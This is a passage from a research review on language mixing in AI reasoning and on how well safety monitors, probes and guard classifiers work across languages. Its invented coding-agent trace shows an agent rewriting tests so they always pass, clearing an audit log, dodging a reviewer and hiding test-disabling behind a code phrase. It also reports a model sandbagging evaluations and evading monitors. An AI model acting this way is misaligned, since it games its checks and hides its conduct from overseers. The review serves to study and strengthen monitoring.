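Surprisingly, R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, which DeepSeek trained to mix languages less. Li and colleagues suggest this is because they always took the most probable next token, which hides switches that would appear only when a model samples less probable ones. The last column also makes the contrast less stark, because R1-Zero wrote a larger share of its tokens outside Chinese. It must therefore have stayed in the other language for longer when it switched. Counting switches would make R1 seem harder to read, while counting foreign tokens would reverse the ranking.

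Li and colleagues tested successive versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning to see how mixing develops. On English problems, the share of mixed responses rose from 25% at the start to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed responses also scored higher on average, a condition under which the training method would reinforce them.

This is suggestive, but the sample was small. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, so each version probably gave only 64 responses. At step 1,200 the few single-language responses scored better than the mixed ones (0.611 against 0.555), yet mixing kept increasing. The model is also unusual, since two larger distilled versions of R1 never switched languages on English problems. Li and colleagues claim that this kind of training promotes mixing, but they call the claim preliminary, partly because the models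 they compared also differ in other stages of training.

### When a switch helps the answer

Most of the language switches in QwQ-32B-Preview resemble those of bilingual people. The model often switched for a single phrase, for example writing "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. The English word is one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two and is more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms and for stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Less often, it switched entirely to the other language after running into difficulty, and often still failed to solve the problem. Longer chains had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of text in the other language.

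To test whether mixing improves accuracy, Li and colleagues blocked every English token while the model worked on Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell 5.6 percentage points, from about 91%. The same block raised accuracy on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers think the model is stronger in Chinese on these questions, so switching to English lowers its accuracy.

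Blocking tokens is an imprecise intervention, as the study acknowledges. It removes any benefit from reasoning in two languages, but also the English names of theorems and the model's usual way of closing an answer. Mixing languages may therefore contribute less than 5.6 points.

The researchers also tested individual switches by forcing or preventing a switch at a given token, letting the model finish, and comparing the final answers. In the MATH500 test data, 1,699 of 2,144 switches did not affect whether the answer was correct, 241 helped and 204 hurt. Some of these were artificial switches at points where both languages were likely. Almost any small change early in a long chain can alter the final answer by chance. Such chance effects would help and hurt about equally often, which is close to what the study found.

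They then trained a probe, a small neural network rather than a linear one, to predict which switches would help. Its inputs were activations from five layers, the direction of the switch, whether the switch was natural, and how evenly the model's next-token probabilities were divided between the languages. During generation, the system blocked switches that the probe classed as harmful and forced those it classed as beneficial. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 points on the Gaokao questions.

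These gains are too small to establish much. Each test split held about a fifth of the problems, so the Gaokao gain amounts to less than one question out of about 24. The probe's decisions on those questions also had almost no net benefit by the study's measure, which adds a point for each good intervention and subtracts one for each bad one. The average score was 0.00014 per switch, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing is a deliberate strategy, but their results better support the weaker claim that mixing helps on some problems and usually makes no difference.

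Developers may have reasons to train models to mix languages. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases, they did better than models that reasoned only in English or only in Korean. A strict reward for language consistency would penalise this style, although anyone who reads both languages could follow it.

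### Switching across 18 languages

Chinese and English both have huge amounts of training text, so results for that pair may not extend to others. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) collected about 7,000 reasoning traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages and 10 scripts. The tasks came from seven datasets and went well beyond maths.

Most non-English prompts led to reasoning dominated by English, but prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai often led to reasoning dominated by Chinese, which is unrelated to them and uses a different script. An operator who added an Arabic-speaking reviewer for Arabic users could therefore still get traces the reviewer can't read. At about 50 traces per combination of model, language and dataset, however, 7,000 traces cover only roughly 140 of 1,890 possible combinations, so a pattern for one language may partly reflect which models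 received prompts in that language.

Models often switched languages to quote the prompt as written or to translate it into a language with more training text. These switches can help a monitor because the trace then contains the model's interpretation of the request, which a reviewer can compare with what the user wrote.

Lin and Jurgens then asked which kinds of mixing are associated with correct answers. They used several measures, two of which are easy to confuse. Switching density is the share of pairs of neighbouring tokens that are in different languages, and balance is how evenly the tokens are divided between languages. A trace with 500 tokens of Thai followed by 500 of English is perfectly balanced but has a density of about 0.001. If it alternated between the two languages at every token, the balance would be the same but the density would be 1.

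In the 7,000 traces, density had no significant relationship with accuracy. Accuracy was higher when the switched words had the right meaning and lower when the trace read more fluently. With Burmese prompts, for example, the mixed reasoning was fluent but often used the wrong terms. Translation wouldn't protect a monitor from such errors, because a faithful translation would preserve them.

The study's second set of results comes from 80,532 later responses by three models and 120 fine-tuned variants of them. The prompts were in Amharic, Hindi, Igbo, Indonesian, Malay, Swahili and Yoruba. Here dense switching did go with wrong answers:

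| Feature of the response | Change in the log-odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Reasoning mainly in English, not the prompt's language | +0.43 |
| More accurate meaning of switched words | +0.18 |
| More even balance of languages | +0.18 |
| Change of language between reasoning and answer | +0.15 |
| Denser switching | −0.10 |
| More fluent switching | −0.07 |

A change of 0.43 would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to 61%. The other effects are smaller. All of these effects are associations, and a model may switch languages more because it is failing to solve a problem, as QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes did.

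The density measure also depends on labelling the language of each word, which the study's tool did with 93.3% accuracy. If its errors were scattered at random through a text in one language, the measured density would be about 0.12. QwQ-32B-Preview switched about once every 217 tokens on Chinese prompts, a density of under 0.005. The errors may well be less random, but they could easily hide light mixing. The fluency scores are rough too, since the model that gave them produced ratings that had a correlation of 0.45 with human ratings on another dataset.

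Fine-tuning can change how models mix languages even when the training data contains no mixed reasoning. After Lin and Jurgens trained models to translate ordinary sentences into English, the models switched languages less densely and chose more accurate words. They also became more likely to start reasoning in a language other than the prompt's. Accuracy in the four low-resource languages rose by 1.7 points. Training on examples of reasoning, whether in one language or mixed, changed almost none of these behaviors. A developer who improves a model's translation may therefore also change which languages its monitor has to read.

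### What different monitors can read

A short invented trace shows how the type of monitor matters. In it, a coding agent has to fix a program that fails its tests. The monitors are a keyword filter that looks for "delete", "bypass" and "hack", a reader who knows only English, and a reader who knows both English and Chinese.

| Line of reasoning | What the agent does | Keyword filter | English-only reader | Multilingual reader |
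|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delete the old build folder." | Routine tidying | False alarm | Correctly ignores it | Correctly ignores it |
| "直接改测试，让它总能通过。" (Just change the test so that it always passes.) | Cheats on the task | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| "然后把 audit log 清空。" (Then empty the audit log.) | Hides the change | Misses it | Can't tell what happens to the log | Catches it |
| "Bypass the reviewer, who would notice." | Avoids a check | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
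| "Water the garden, then submit." | Switches off the remaining tests | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The fourth line is enough for all three monitors to flag the trace. Without it, only the multilingual reader would catch the misbehaviour. The keyword filter would still flag the line about the build folder, but someone who checked that line would probably dismiss the alarm.

A good translation into English would solve the English-only reader's problem with the second and third lines. The translator would have to handle each stretch of text separately, since the third line contains both languages. Errors like the lost negations that Wang and Hu found could still matter, because "don't change the test" and "change the test" require opposite verdicts.

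Translation can't reveal a hidden meaning that a phrase acquired during training. Suppose "water the garden" came to stand for switching off tests. The phrase is already plain English, and if the agent wrote it in Chinese, a perfect translation would still be about gardening. A careful reader might find the phrase odd in a programming task, and a monitor that also saw the agent's actions could notice that the tests stop running whenever it appears. Neither method depends on knowing more languages. The phrase would also meet the language requirement of the legibility score from Emmons and colleagues, while mixed-language text would fail it even if it were easy to translate. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the words have their usual meanings.

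About 4% of QwQ-32B-Preview's tokens on Chinese prompts were in another language. If incriminating sentences were spread evenly through the reasoning, someone who read only Chinese would miss about 4% of them. But the model's complete switches to another language tended to come when it was stuck, and a model that can't solve a task honestly may be more likely to consider cheating. The unread 4% of tokens could therefore contain much more than 4% of the evidence.

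### What developers report about the language of reasoning

DeepSeek's account of R1 discusses language mixing unusually directly, but as a limit on the model's capabilities rather than an obstacle to monitoring. OpenAI's most recent account, *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, covers monitoring but does not discuss language. It states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

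The overview doesn't attribute any of this to the language of the reasoning, and a multilingual monitor would be no better at finding information the model leaves out. OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, the hiding of one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. This finding is the closest any of these reports comes to addressing private meanings.

According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), part of Astra's reasoning isn't in natural language because of its new architecture. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised The Information, which broke the story, for causing undue alarm, and said that the company had limited its use of the technique. Reasoning outside natural language differs from reasoning that mixes languages because there is no text to translate. OpenAI's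 overview doesn't name the architecture as a cause of the decline in monitorability.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces 13 evaluations in 24 environments and uses them to study how longer reasoning, more reinforcement learning and larger-scale pretraining affect monitorability. Developers could run the same environments with prompts in several languages to test whether monitorability also varies with language.

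### The missing detection rates

None of these studies measures how often a monitor catches misbehaviour in naturally mixed reasoning. Li and colleagues and Lin and Jurgens checked whether the model's answers were right, which is little evidence of whether someone reading the trace would notice a plan to cheat. Emmons and colleagues gave their judge artificially mixed reasoning, but they tested its legibility rather than whether the judge could detect misbehaviour.

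Natural examples would take some effort to collect. R1 mixed languages on 27% of the Chinese prompts in Li's test. If 5% of its traces on another set of tasks contained misbehaviour, and 27% of those mixed languages, researchers would need almost 15,000 traces to find 200 with both. They would need about a third as many from a model that mixes more, such as QwQ-32B-Preview. Bilingual annotators could then rewrite each trace in a single language, so that any difference in the monitor's recall between the two versions would come from the mixing and not from the kind of task.

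## Trials of ways to make monitors work in more languages

A monitor built on English can fail in another language for several reasons, and each calls for a different repair:

| Problem in the new language | Possible repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift, but harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones | Reset the threshold | A few labelled examples |
| The best layer for English is a poor one for this language | Choose a layer where translations look alike | Translated sentences without labels |
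| Harmfulness lies along a different direction | Train on several languages | Labelled examples in those languages |
| The model represents harm weakly | Translate into English, or use a separate classifier | Another model that handles the language better |

Researchers have tried all of these on prompts or toxic text, but hardly at all on written reasoning.

### Resetting the threshold with a few examples

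Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, so they tested how many examples an operator would need to correct for this. In the simplest version, they kept the harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and chose the threshold with the best F1 on a few harmful and harmless prompts in the new language. One or two examples per class often improved F1 on separate test prompts. Computing a new direction from the same examples usually worked less well, probably because it requires estimating thousands of numbers instead of one.

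Their main classifier uses more than one direction. They compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, stack the ten vectors in a matrix and take its top ten right singular vectors, B. These are ten perpendicular directions that cover the same space as the originals. Each prompt's activation, h, then becomes a list of ten numbers, and a logistic regression turns the list into a score:

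z = Bᵀh, g(z) = w · z + c

The classifier flags the prompt if g(z) is above a threshold τ. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so using ten dimensions discards nothing that the ten directions contain. The regression can then weight the directions differently instead of averaging them, which helped slightly. Across all three models and calibration sets of up to 64 examples per class, average F1 was 0.776 with one dimension and 0.810 with ten.

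The paper is inconsistent about how the new examples set the threshold τ. According to the text, τ is chosen using those examples alone, but the pseudocode also includes the high-resource prompts. These would outnumber 32 new examples by about 60 to one, so the new examples could hardly change τ. But the new examples had a large effect on Llama, which suggests that the text is correct.

Aziz and colleagues also calibrated the classifier on one low-resource language and tested it on the others:

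| Model | F1, same language | F1, other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

With Gemma, an operator could collect examples in whichever low-resource language has reviewers available. With Llama, this would be a mistake, because its F1 of 0.628 is lower than the score of a classifier that flags every prompt. Such a classifier would have an F1 of about 0.70, since the test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts per language. The researchers found no consistent pattern by language family or script that would help an operator choose a substitute language.

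A threshold based on very few examples is also unreliable. In the invented English probe from earlier, harmless scores are centred on 0 and harmful scores on 3, with a standard deviation of 1. If the threshold is set halfway between one harmful and one harmless example, the false-alarm rate averages 11%, but about one time in six it exceeds 21%. An operator who draws examples only once faces this risk, which does not show up in an average over many random draws, such as the ten that Aziz and colleagues used.

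The native speakers' prompts described earlier came from MultiJail and from IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian and several regional languages. Gemma's best classifiers did well on both, but Llama's ten-dimensional classifier reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.765 on MultiJail and 0.713 on IndoSafety. The extra dimensions didn't help Qwen or Gemma on these unfamiliar prompts, since both did best with the single direction and one calibration example per class. The harmless half of these tests was still easy.

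### From flags to refusals

Aziz and colleagues used the calibrated classifier in the experiment described earlier, which steers the model by adding the harmfulness direction for flagged prompts and removing it for the rest. They measured success by selectivity, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, and compared their method with two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer. The averages over three models and six low-resource languages were:

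| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| Their method, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Their method, with 32 new examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, with the same data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, with the same data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

CAST did no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer scored 6.8 partly because it was retrained on data that didn't suit it; with its original data, it averaged 29.4. Even so, both baselines fell well short of 54.5. The 32 examples mattered most for Llama, where the version without them lowered selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 and the version with them raised it to 41.5.

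The method added 0.7–2.2% to the time needed to generate 128 tokens, compared with 3.4–13.6% for CAST and 8.7–10.1% for AdaSteer. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test hardly changed.

If an operator can block flagged prompts, doing so is a better use of the classifier than steering, because Qwen and Llama often answer flagged prompts even after steering. With steering, Qwen refused 63% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, Gemma 91% and Llama 48%. Blocking every flagged prompt as well would have stopped 88%, 91% and 74%, respectively, but every false alarm would then block a harmless request.

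On IndoSafety, steering only the prompts that a classifier flagged raised refusals of harmful prompts by 44 to 74 percentage points, within four points of the increase from steering every prompt. But this test had only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have matched that increase exactly. Llama's classifier missed 5.5% of the harmful prompts. If the balanced accuracy of 0.713 describes the same classifier, it must also have flagged about half of the harmless prompts.

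### Choosing a layer where languages look alike

To avoid a layer that suits only English, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, chose the layer before training any classifier. They ran English sentences and their translations through a model and calculated a universality score for each layer:

U = average similarity of translations − average similarity of unrelated sentences

Similarity here is the cosine similarity between the activations of an English sentence and those of a sentence in another language, with activations averaged over each sentence's tokens. A high U means the activations depend more on a sentence's meaning than on its language. In Llama 3.3 70B, U was highest at layer 57 of 81.

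OMNIGuard, their monitor, is a small neural network that reads this layer. They trained it on 2,800 English prompts and their translations, covering 29 natural languages and 8 ciphers, such as shifting every letter by two places. The tests added 24 natural languages and 12 ciphers not used in training, for a total of 73 languages and ciphers. Average accuracy was 86% on the natural languages and 73% on the ciphers.

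On four sets of toxic and harmless text, accuracy was 73% at layer 57, the layer the score chose, compared with 68% at layer 75, 64% at layer 10 and 59% at the last layer. None of the other layers tested was near layer 57, so the results support avoiding very early and very late layers more than they support choosing layer 57 exactly.

Verma and colleagues also compared OMNIGuard with guard models, separate language models that classify prompts. PolyGuard had trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages:

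| Monitor | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGuard | 88% | 86% | 73% |
| PolyGuard | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| AegisGuard (stricter version) | 88% | 76% | 83% |

The accuracies behind OMNIGuard's lead in low-resource languages mostly measure recall, so the lead is less impressive than it looks. Another guard in the comparison flagged almost nothing and scored under 6% on nine of the 13 benchmarks, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. A monitor can do well on them by flagging too much. On the four benchmarks with a substantial share of harmless text, PolyGuard beat OMNIGuard by one to three points. In the languages that were new to OMNIGuard, it averaged 82% against 75% for a retrained PolyGuard, but PolyGuard was about a point ahead on both benchmarks that included harmless text.

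Over-flagging might also explain OMNIGuard's fairly high accuracy in some languages where the underlying model classified sentence sentiment little better than chance. AegisGuard's 83% on ciphers suggests the same explanation. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OMNIGuard may fail if the underlying model doesn't understand the language.

OMNIGuard's clearest advantage is speed. Like other probes, it reuses the main model's activations, so it took only 0.04 seconds on a benchmark that took the fastest guard model 4.85 seconds and PolyGuard 410 seconds.

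Aziz and colleagues trained their own version of OMNIGuard on the ten high-resource languages and fine-tuned it on the same few examples as their classifier. OMNIGuard improved with more examples, but their simpler classifier did about as well or better, especially on Qwen. The comparison is fair in that both methods get the same data, but it leaves out the low-resource languages that OMNIGuard's creators normally include in training.

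### Training on several languages

Datta and colleagues' hallucination detectors did much better in Urdu after training on five languages than after training on English alone. This is the best evidence that training on several languages can correct for a changed direction.

A direction based on several high-resource languages may also work better than one based on English alone. Aziz and colleagues found that, in Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction based on ten languages reduced refusals more than removing the English direction did. In Llama, the effects were similar. This experiment tested what controls refusal, so it is only indirect evidence that a monitor would improve.

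Few developers can collect labelled examples in 100 languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier that is trained on 13 languages and meant to cover 100. Its developers group the languages by similarity, choose one or two high-resource languages from each group and translate the training data into those. The approach assumes that a monitor transfers best between similar languages. Aziz and colleagues found no such pattern when they calibrated on one low-resource language and tested on another, but they studied only six languages and used a different kind of classifier.

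Other developers translate training data into the languages they want to cover. For *IndicGuard* (2026), researchers used Google Translate to produce about 25,000 training examples in each of ten Indian languages, with filters meant to preserve the details that make a request harmful. They translated the test examples the same way. Translation errors, such as a dropped "not", can therefore make labels wrong in both sets, and a classifier that learns patterns typical of Google Translate's output will score higher on the test than on messages from real users.

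Training on translated attacks can also lead a classifier to treat a language itself as suspicious. If Swahili appears in the training data mostly as a way to disguise attacks, the easiest rule to learn is to flag Swahili. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware, describes a guard model trained on both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages. For each narrow category of harm, Astroware wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different intent. Training on these hard negatives is the right response to the weakness that Balani and Panda found in probes. Astroware reports a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and a miss rate of 9.5% for its smaller model, averaged over seven benchmarks. Those benchmarks are mainly in English, so the figures are weak evidence about the other 45 languages.

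Anthropic also trains its classifiers on translated examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreaks among its ways of varying the synthetic training data. The complete system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. Both figures cover all of the system's protections, so they don't show the effect of wider language coverage alone. *MrGuard* (2025) instead trains a guard to reason about a prompt before judging it. The paper reports better results across languages. As an example of the problem, it describes a guard that caught a harmful prompt in English but missed the same prompt in Chinese.

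### Translating into English before monitoring

An operator can translate everything into English instead of training a monitor on new languages. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tests this on toxic text in 17 languages, labelled by human annotators. The researchers translated each text with one of several systems, ran an English classifier on the result and compared its AUROC with that of classifiers that read the original.

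Translation outperformed the direct classifier in 13 of 16 languages when the classifier was trained on a different kind of text from the test data, but in only three of seven when the training and test data came from the same source. An operator with good labelled data in a language should therefore probably train a direct classifier on it, but most languages don't have such data.

The comparison somewhat favours translation because the researchers picked the best result for each approach, and translation had more options. It could combine several translation systems with several English classifiers, while a language such as Kannada had only one direct classifier. When both approaches used the same classifier, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

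Translating first had a larger advantage over a multilingual classifier in languages with more web text and better translation systems. Translation may therefore help least in the languages where monitors most need improvement. But when the monitor was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, that simply gave a verdict, translating first improved its accuracy in six of the seven low-resource languages. Llama also did the translating, so it must have extracted information from the original text that it failed to use when judging that text directly. A small English classifier was more accurate than Llama with translation in six of those seven languages.

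Models with safety training sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, so the classifier sees a polite English refusal instead of an insult. Fine-tuning Llama on translation examples reduced refusals in every language and improved AUROC in 11 of 17, mostly high-resource ones. In some low-resource languages, the fine-tuned translator made toxicity detection worse. An operator could also treat a refusal to translate as an alarm, but detecting refusals is unreliable. Annotators found that only 40% of the Levantine Arabic texts an automatic tool had marked as refused were real refusals.

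These results on toxic comments are only a rough guide to safety monitoring, because a harmful request may be polite. The meaning of a request also depends more on small words, so the lost negations that Wang and Hu found in Swahili would be a serious problem.

There is even less evidence about translating reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a separate model that would turn illegible reasoning into readable text for a monitor, but does not test it. Zhao and colleagues translated reasoning into English, but measured only whether a model could still find the answer. Translation could also take a lot of compute and delay the monitor, because a translator would first have to read the very long reasoning that models write in languages such as Telugu and produce an English version.

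Emmons and colleagues suggest flagging every unexpected change of language, which takes less work than translation. But in Li's test, this rule would have flagged R1 on more than a quarter of the harmless Chinese maths problems.

### Repairs for a weak signal

If a model represents harm only weakly in some language, a new threshold can make a monitor look better than it is. Balani and Panda make this objection to the work of Aziz and colleagues, and a calculation supports it. In language C from the first invented example, harmful scores average only one standard deviation above harmless ones. If the two groups are equally large, the threshold with the best F1 gives an F1 of 0.72, which sounds respectable. At that threshold, the monitor catches 86% of harmful prompts but also flags more than half of the harmless ones.

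Using a different layer, or a direction trained on the new language, can help only if the signal is stronger at that layer or along that direction. An easy variation is to read more of the prompt's tokens. Balani and Panda cite work by Doda in which probes on the final token missed evidence of harm at earlier positions. Their own probe has the same limitation. OMNIGuard avoids it by averaging over all tokens, though this may dilute the signal.

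If the signal is weak at every layer and token, translation and separate classifiers are the most promising repairs because they don't depend on the monitored model's activations. They still need a model that understands the language, and translators and classifiers often do badly in the same languages as the monitored model. They can help most when the monitored model is small and the translator is much better at the language.

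A weak probe may still be useful alongside a text classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a later paper from Anthropic, reports that a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do. Suppose that, at a 5% false-alarm rate, a probe catches 30% of harmful Swahili prompts and a classifier run on English translations catches 70%. If their errors are independent, raising an alarm whenever either one does would catch 79%, but false alarms would rise to about 10%. The classifier alone would catch 81% at that false-alarm rate, so combining them this way doesn't help. A suitably weighted sum of the two scores would catch 79% while keeping false alarms at 5%.

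Anthropic's comparison did not test the monitors across languages, and their errors may be less independent in Swahili if both handle the same unusual words poorly. Kramár and colleagues found that changes in the type of input remain difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers.

The remaining option is to strengthen the signal inside the model. Balani and Panda suggest giving the model a new vocabulary, so that languages such as Telugu and Amharic need fewer tokens per word. They don't test this, and the result of a test could be hard to interpret. The model would have to learn the new tokens by training on more text in the language, and that training might improve its representation of harm even if the number of tokens made no difference. A fair comparison would train a copy of the model with the old vocabulary on the same extra text.

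They also suggest steering, which means adding the English harmfulness direction to the activations, to see whether harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate, but they don't test this either. Adding the same vector to every prompt's activations leaves the gap between the two groups unchanged at that layer. Separation could improve only at later layers, if the shift affects harmful and harmless prompts differently there. Aziz and colleagues avoid this problem by steering only the prompts that a classifier flags, but this depends on a classifier that can already tell the two groups apart.
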